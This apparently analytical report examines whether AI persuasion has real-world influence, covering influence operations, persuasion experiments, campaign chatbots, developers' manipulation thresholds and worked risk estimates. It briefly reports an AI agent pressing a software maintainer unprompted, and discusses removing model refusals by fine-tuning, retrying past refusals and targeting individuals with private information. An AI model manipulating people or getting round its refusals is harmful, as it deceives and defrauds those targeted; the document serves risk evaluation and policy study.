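Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert campaigns that used ChatGPT to spread political messages from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises the first report, which covered five operations. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, meaning that none gained a real audience. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

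Developers can report only the operations they catch, though, and clumsy bulk posting is probably easier to catch than more careful activity. Operators can also run openly available models on their own computers, where no developer sees what they write. The reports are good evidence that access to a capable model doesn't guarantee an audience, but weaker evidence that no operation has reached one.

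Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, and extending it to fraud would be a mistake. A reply rate of 1.7% is discouraging for a candidate who needs half the voters, but a fraudster with a stolen list of pension savers could make a lot of money from it. Fraud is also less publicly visible than an election, because victims may be too embarrassed to report it or may not know that a model wrote the messages.

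Models may also try to persuade people unprompted. In an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an AI agent pressed a real software maintainer without being asked to, and the maintainer refused.

### Reaching people and holding their attention

Tadepalli, Linch and Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, all accept that models persuade well in experiments but doubt that this has led to visible influence. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. Tadepalli describes experiments as "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have volunteered for a long conversation and trust the model as a source by default. In an election, people can ignore the message, distrust the sender, or hear the other side's reply an hour later.

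Linch weighs the evidence more formally and estimates that current models are somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships and shaping what large groups believe. This estimate is lower than the experiment with professional canvassers suggests. The broad definition explains some of the difference, because a model could be more persuasive than canvassers in a ten-minute text conversation and still be poor at winning a following.

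Tadepalli supports his case with the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, and the polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He argues that effective AI persuasion should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans instead. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the experiments that worry people mostly involve conversations rather than advertisements. The polls would also already include anyone who changed their mind before the last survey. And if the advertisements had gained the Republicans one point, a polling error of four points the other way could easily have hidden it.

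*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) supports the argument much better, because it varied the setting directly. The eight-week experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

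The open conversation, which put people in the typical laboratory situation, moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier examples, that is 9 points out of 100, very close to the average in the British experiments. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or less than one point.

The true covert effect could be slightly larger than the estimate. If the three groups were equal in size and earlier and later opinions had a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error would be about 0.05 standard deviations, so the true effect could be as high as two points. The average also doesn't distinguish a chatbot that argued badly from one that seldom had the chance to argue. If most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, the result is weak evidence about topics they bring up every day, such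 as their health or relationships.

### How people react to AI outreach

People's attitudes to being contacted by AI affect whether they will listen. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to contact them. The study randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether a human or a chatbot would talk to them.

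The table shows how far each change moved the average answer on a seven-point scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK | AI instead of a human, US | AI instead of a human, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | −0.18 | −0.23* | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Feels like a threat to freedom | +0.87* | +0.79* | +0.19* | +0.27* |
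| Acceptable | −0.50* | −0.57* | −0.58* | −0.55* |
| Has a positive impact | −0.30* | −0.31* | −0.44* | −0.31* |
| Would avoid future contact | +0.42* | +0.56* | +0.38* | +0.50* |
| Thinks worse of the organisation | +0.38* | +0.40* | +0.55* | +0.48* |

People disliked AI outreach and thought worse of the organisation behind it, but they were no less willing to take part. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to a chatbot than to a human. That fits a claim by Jessica Alter of the group Tech for Campaigns, who told CBS News that chatbots may reach voters who wouldn't talk to someone at the door.

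These answers are about an imagined encounter, and people are poor at predicting how they would act in one. Average willingness in the US was 3.6 out of 7, but fewer than 2% of the voters whom Parsi's campaign texted had a conversation. The survey also told people they would be dealing with AI. In most American states a campaign doesn't have to disclose this, so voters who would object may never learn that they are dealing with AI.

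### Why influence could exist and go unnoticed

The Reddit experiment is a good reason to doubt that we would notice AI persuasion in real use. According to the draft, no user of r/ChangeMyView suggested during those four months that AI had written the accounts' comments, and the accounts earned over 10,000 points of reputation. If the researchers had never come forward, an observer looking for AI persuasion on the forum would have found none.

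Campaigns have also had little time to learn. Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns are "still very much in the experimental stage". Their chatbots may also be much weaker than the ones in experiments. The vendor Convos.ai restricts its chatbot to material supplied by the campaign. That reduces the risk of embarrassing errors, but it may also remove much of the information that seems to make models persuasive. Cautious design may therefore partly explain the poor results of 2026, and a less scrupulous sender would not be so cautious.

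Experiments may also underestimate how persuasive models are, as Linch points out. Ethical limits keep researchers from trying the most manipulative methods, and published experiments often test models that newer ones have already replaced. This is compatible with Tadepalli's argument, because a model could be more persuasive than experiments show and still have little influence if few people listen to it.

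A more fundamental objection is that attention may not stay scarce. One commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could influence a target's allies and social media as well as the target, and that people might be unable to avoid it even if they tried. An assistant that someone consults every day already has their attention. Kalla's experiment is some evidence against this worry, since its covert chatbot was already part of people's routines and had little effect. But the experiment tested one chatbot arguing about one policy, and its users could still get news and friends' opinions elsewhere.

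### How much an absence of visible effects can establish

Seeing no influence is evidence against it only to the extent that we would otherwise have seen it. Suppose that before an election we think it equally likely that chatbots will swing a race by five points or have no effect. If analysts would notice a five-point swing 80% of the time, and they notice nothing, the probability that it happened drops from 50% to

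0.2 / (0.2 + 1) = 17%.

If they would notice a half-point swing only 5% of the time, the same lack of reports lowers the probability of that swing from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or about 49%. The uneventful midterms are therefore strong evidence against chatbots already swinging elections by large margins, but almost no evidence against small effects, which could still decide a close race.

Some kinds of influence would never appear in an election result. If ChatGPT's memory nudges Democrats and Republicans further towards their own parties, the two shifts could cancel out in the vote even as voters became more divided. A national average would also hide severe harm to a few people. Nor would an election with no visible effect from AI show that models lack the ability to persuade, because low use, a weak chatbot or an inattentive public would produce the same result.

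Campaigns could replace much of this guesswork by leaving a random part of their contact list untexted and later surveying both groups. The comparison would have to include the people who ignored the texts, since those who reply are probably unusual. This method would need a very large list, but campaigns that send millions of texts already have one.

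## From evaluation results to estimates of risk

Before any campaign or fraudster has used a model, its developers have to decide whether to release it, so they start from test scores. To judge from a score how dangerous the model is, they also need to choose what to compare the score with, estimate how many people the model could reach, and decide how much harm they would accept.

### Google DeepMind's critical level

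Google added manipulation to the risks covered by its safety policy in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The latest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company added no safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

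Google describes this level as exploratory and gives no number for it. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning evaluations" and checks the results against an alert threshold, which is set below the critical level to give Google time to react before a model gets there. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google's staff, with outside experts where needed, assess how close it is to the critical level. If they think it is still far away, they may adjust the alert threshold. Google treats a model that hasn't reached the critical level as acceptable to release.

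King calls the experiments in the UK, the US and India the foundation for how Google tests its models for manipulation, including Gemini 3 Pro. The model knew only what participants told it, and it was compared with one-sided information cards, which fits the idea of a baseline without generative AI. But these results are far from an estimate of "severe harm". In the finance experiment, manipulative instructions gave an odds ratio of 3.44 for a flipped choice between two imaginary funds. We can't infer from that figure how many savers a fraudster would reach or how much those savers would lose, and Google doesn't state in the framework what odds ratio would trigger the alert.

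Google first assesses what a model could do without safeguards. If the model has reached a critical level, the company then looks at how often it refuses harmful requests and how well it resists attempts to get round its refusals. This order is sensible because refusals would otherwise hide ability. But it works only if the first assessment leaves the safeguards out, and Akbulut and colleagues suspected that safety training had weakened Gemini's arguments about health.

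In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes Google's new, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set these for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation. A model that could help cheat a few hundred savers might therefore not reach any threshold. The reviewer also complains that Google doesn't explain who can block a release or when outside experts would take part.

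### OpenAI's rating and what replaced it

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. In 2024, it rated o1 as medium for persuasion. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or lower in every category once safeguards were in place.

The tests behind that rating differed in the context they gave the model and in whether they compared it with humans. On the ChangeMyView posts, o1 had the poster's own reasons, and OpenAI compared its replies with human ones, setting the threshold for superhuman persuasion at the 95th percentile. In MakeMePay, o1 had only what the simulated target revealed, and OpenAI had no human con artist to compare it with. A model that refused to take part in MakeMePay would also have raised less money.

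In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now tracks three other categories of capability. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, and by restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse. The Model Spec is relevant to willingness and propensity, but it can't show how persuasive a model is when somebody gets round the rules. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, under an October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, models should help users make their own decisions, and OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully follow it.

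OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework defines the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets three tiers of capability each for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI explains that its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The framework therefore names no persuasion test, no rule for refusals and no comparison that would set a threshold.

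For other risks, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It can't apply the same caution to manipulation if manipulation has no threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework again, but because of cybersecurity.

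### Anthropic and the European Code

Anthropic also has two frameworks. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, according to a summary Anthropic updated in July 2026. Manipulation appears only in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. When Anthropic announced that framework in December 2025, it didn't list manipulation among the risks covered. In the July summary, Anthropic lists manipulation and refers to a system of tiers, but doesn't explain what evidence would move a model from one tier to the next.

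Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each new model family. It also has outside experts test how its models respond on subjects covered by its usage policy. Such testing mainly measures how willing a model is to comply. In the tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 refused nearly every game of MakeMePay, so its score would give a regulator almost no information about how well the model could run a scam.

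The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. These developers commit to assessing risks that include harmful manipulation.

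Companies that sign the Code agree to set and justify their own "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk they identify, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). They also agree to base decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether the risk is acceptable, according to the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Akbulut and colleagues note that the Code and the AI Act define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, so counting manipulative cues wouldn't be enough to show that a model is dangerous in this sense.

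The published policies on manipulation do not seem to meet the requirement for a measurable threshold. Google gives a definition but no number, and OpenAI's definition isn't divided into tiers. OpenAI's public document summarizes the framework it uses for the Code, so regulators may see more detail, but the company describes its approach as exploratory, which suggests there isn't much more to see. Because the research is immature, a company can fairly set a provisional number. It has less excuse for setting none, because in deciding to release a model it has judged the risk acceptable by some standard, even an unwritten one.

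### From a score to a number of people

A rough calculation shows what a threshold would have to take into account. Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to contact a million people. All the inputs here are invented. Two percent reply and have a conversation, 5 in 100 of those change their minds because of it, and a third of those still hold the new view some months later:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 333 people.

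Most tests in this field estimate only the third number. The "5 in 100" has to be the difference from a control group, measured in people, but many experiments report the average change in points.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Conversations that take place as intended | People who change their minds | People who stay changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
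| Personal context raises the effect from 5 to 6 in 100 | 20,000 | 1,200 | 400 |
| The model carries out only 36% of requests | 7,200 | 360 | 120 |
| 10% of people engage instead of 2% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,667 |

Context increases the effect by a fifth here, which adds 67 people. That increase is generous compared with the British political experiments, where personal details added 0.43 points to an effect of 9.4. The proportional gain in those experiments would raise 333 to about 349. The difference in engagement is far larger, but a persuasion test with paid volunteers doesn't measure engagement.

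The 36% is the share of paragraphs in which GPT-5.6 Sol argued for a falsehood as asked. Using it here assumes that the campaign gives up whenever the model declines. If the campaign tried each request up to three times, and each attempt had an independent 36% chance of working, the model would carry out 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%, of requests, and 246 people would stay changed. The true figure would probably be lower, since a model that declines a request once is likely to decline it again. But the campaign could also switch to a different model, in which case the refusals would protect the developer's reputation more than the public.

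Elicitation can affect an estimate of risk as much as refusal does. The information prompt roughly halved GPT-5's effect in the American experiments, so an evaluator who used only that prompt would have estimated 180 people instead of 333.

The inputs also depend on each other. If a campaign raised engagement to 10% with a catchier opening text, the additional people might be less interested and harder to persuade. If they were half as likely to change their minds as the original 2%, the campaign would persuade 1,000 people instead of 1,667. Multiplying a laboratory effect by the audience of a popular chatbot can overestimate persuasion for the same reason. Kalla's covert chatbot had its users' attention for eight weeks and still moved them by less than a point.

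The estimate therefore needs a range. Suppose engagement, the effect and its persistence could each be half or double the assumed value. The result would then range from 42 people if all three were halved to 2,667 if all three were doubled. If the errors were independent, a more reasonable range would be roughly 100 to 1,100, which comes from dividing and multiplying 333 by 2^√3, or about 3.3. The gain of 67 people from personal context is small compared with either range.

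### When 333 people are too many

The same number can be trivial or serious depending on what people do next. If 333 voters in one constituency switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about 667 votes, since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That could reverse a close result. The same number of switches spread across a country would probably change nothing, and the other side might also have a chatbot, which could offset the effect.

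For fraud, it hardly matters whether the persuasion lasts. If our saver transfers her pension to a criminal on Tuesday, changing her mind on Wednesday doesn't help her. All 1,000 people who were persuaded would count, so at $100,000 each the loss would be $100 million. OpenAI's governance framework includes losses of more than $1 billion from a single incident in its definition of systemic risk. The fraudster would have to contact more than ten million people at the same rates to cause losses that large, and it would still be a matter of judgment whether ten thousand separate thefts are a single incident.

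The estimate also depends on the baseline. Suppose a model that is already available persuades 5 people in 100, and a new one persuades 6. In the political example, the new model adds 400 people compared with a world without AI, but 67 compared with the existing model. Google measures the critical level against a world without AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other companies' models can do and how well they are protected.

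That is reasonable for one company deciding about one release, since withholding its model wouldn't stop anyone from using the others. But if every company reasons this way, each can release a model slightly more persuasive than the last without any single release looking dangerous. Ten gains of 67 people would add up to 670, twice the original total. A regulator can avoid this by measuring all models against the same fixed baseline.

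### One important person

The calculation works for large groups because individual differences average out, but it doesn't work for a single target, such as a minister, a judge, or the one employee who can approve a large payment.

Suppose again that a chatbot persuades 5 people in 100. Everyone might have a 5% chance of giving in, or five people in every hundred might be certain to give in while the rest never would. A campaign that reaches 20,000 people would persuade about 1,000 in either case, but the difference matters a great deal to someone trying to influence a particular finance director. A trial in which each volunteer talks to the chatbot only once can't distinguish the two cases.

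Private information can show what kind of person the target is. Suppose one person in a thousand has a secret gambling debt, and a chatbot that knows about it can raise the chance of persuading them from 5% to 50%. In a trial with ordinary volunteers, giving the chatbot everyone's secrets would raise the average success rate from 5% to only 5.045%. The evaluator would conclude that private information was useless, even though it would make a finance director with such a debt ten times as likely to give in.

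An attacker may also have several ways to succeed. If any one of 20 employees can release the money and each has a 5% chance of being fooled, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. It would be lower if the first employee to become suspicious warned the others. A persuader that seems weak in an evaluation, with an average effect of 5%, might therefore still be good enough for an attacker who needs only one success.

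OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are mostly about public opinion and democratic processes, which suit the crowd calculation. To study the single target, an evaluator could recruit people whose job is to approve payments and, with their consent, include a few model-written requests in a month of simulated work. The important results would be the highest success rate in any identifiable group and what information the model had about that group, because an attacker would look for both. Since the test couldn't use anyone's real secrets, it would probably underestimate what a blackmailer could do, and the evaluator should describe the result as a lower bound.

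### What a low score can rule out

A low score is reassuring if the test gave the model a fair chance to succeed. Suppose a developer has trained a version of a model to comply, tried several sets of instructions, and given it the information a fraudster would have. If the model then persuades 1 real person in 1,000, and the confidence interval excludes rates above 3 in 1,000, we can reasonably conclude that the model won't make this kind of fraud much easier, at least until somebody finds a better way to use it.

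A low score is much weaker evidence of low risk if the model got it by refusing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, refused nearly every game of MakeMePay in tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues. A fraudster who downloads it could remove most of those refusals with further training, a method that worked on GPT-4o. The score without refusals is therefore more relevant for a downloadable model. Both scores matter for a model available only through its developer's service, because the developer can watch for people who try to get around the refusals.

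Missing context is easier to detect in the transcripts than in the score. If the saver never said why she distrusted managed funds and the chatbot had to guess, it would be worth running a test in which the chatbot knew the reason.

Weak elicitation is the hardest problem to rule out, since nobody can try every prompt. In its governance framework, OpenAI therefore treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Google tries to allow for the problem by testing models with additional tools and computing power. According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler criticised the company's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. His criticism wasn't specifically about persuasion, but it applies here, given how much a reward model improved a small Llama model in the British experiments.

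High scores can also be misleading. A simulated target may give in to simple repetition, and a paid volunteer may spend nine minutes on a message that a voter would delete. A developer who sees a high score should first check whether the effect appears with real people, then whether it lasts and holds when they have something to lose. If savers say they would move their pensions but won't risk five pounds on the new fund, what they said was a poor guide to what they would do.

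A high score may also reflect good arguments. A chatbot that persuades many people to get a vaccine by answering their questions accurately would score well on a test of efficacy. If a regulator limited only the persuasion effect, a developer could comply by making its model less informative. The limit would have to depend on how the model persuades as well as how much, and the available judges of manipulative language are not yet reliable enough to support such a limit.

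### Precaution or proof

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects strongly to the removal of persuasion, which OpenAI did not even keep as a research category, its label for risks that it doesn't yet track but still wants to study. He also rejects defending only against dangers that one can describe in detail. He was writing mainly about autonomous AI systems, but his reasoning fits persuasion well, because a capable manipulator would presumably use methods that evaluators haven't thought of. On r/ChangeMyView, nobody noticed the model-written comments for four months, so a developer that waits for visible harm may wait too long.

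There are also serious reasons to demand evidence. Influence operations caught so far have had small audiences, and covert persuasion over eight weeks had little effect. Delaying a model also keeps it from everyone who would have used it for something else. OpenAI has a practical reason to prefer monitoring, too. An influence operation may consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless, and a developer can see the pattern only when people use the model. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. That would make sense if the harm depends mostly on who sends the messages and how platforms respond.

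Part of this dispute is about numbers that nobody has agreed on. Suppose that delaying a release costs 1 unit, releasing a dangerous model costs 50, and a delay would prevent that harm. Delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1/50, or 2%. Before testing, the developer puts this chance at 10%. The model then gets a low score on a test that would catch a dangerous model 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance that it is dangerous falls to

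(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%,

so the developer should still wait. If the test would catch 90% of dangerous models, the chance falls to 1.1% and the developer should release the model. Someone who thought the initial chance was 1% would release it without any test. People can therefore look at the same low score and reach opposite decisions without either of them misreading it.

The test's sensitivity is the number evaluators can do most to improve, and better elicitation, realistic context and tests on people all raise it. The consequences of a wrong result depend more on the kind of harm. Google recommends only moderate protection against theft of models that reach the manipulation level, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That expectation is plausible for political opinion, which people can reconsider and opponents can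 contest, but much less plausible for a stolen pension or a payment that one deceived employee has approved.

Precaution is also more important when a developer can't withdraw a model after release. A company that finds fraudsters using its chatbot can close their accounts and retrain the model. But if it has published the model for download, it can't detect fraud by monitoring use, and it can't fix the downloaded copies if a test it skipped before release later reveals a problem.
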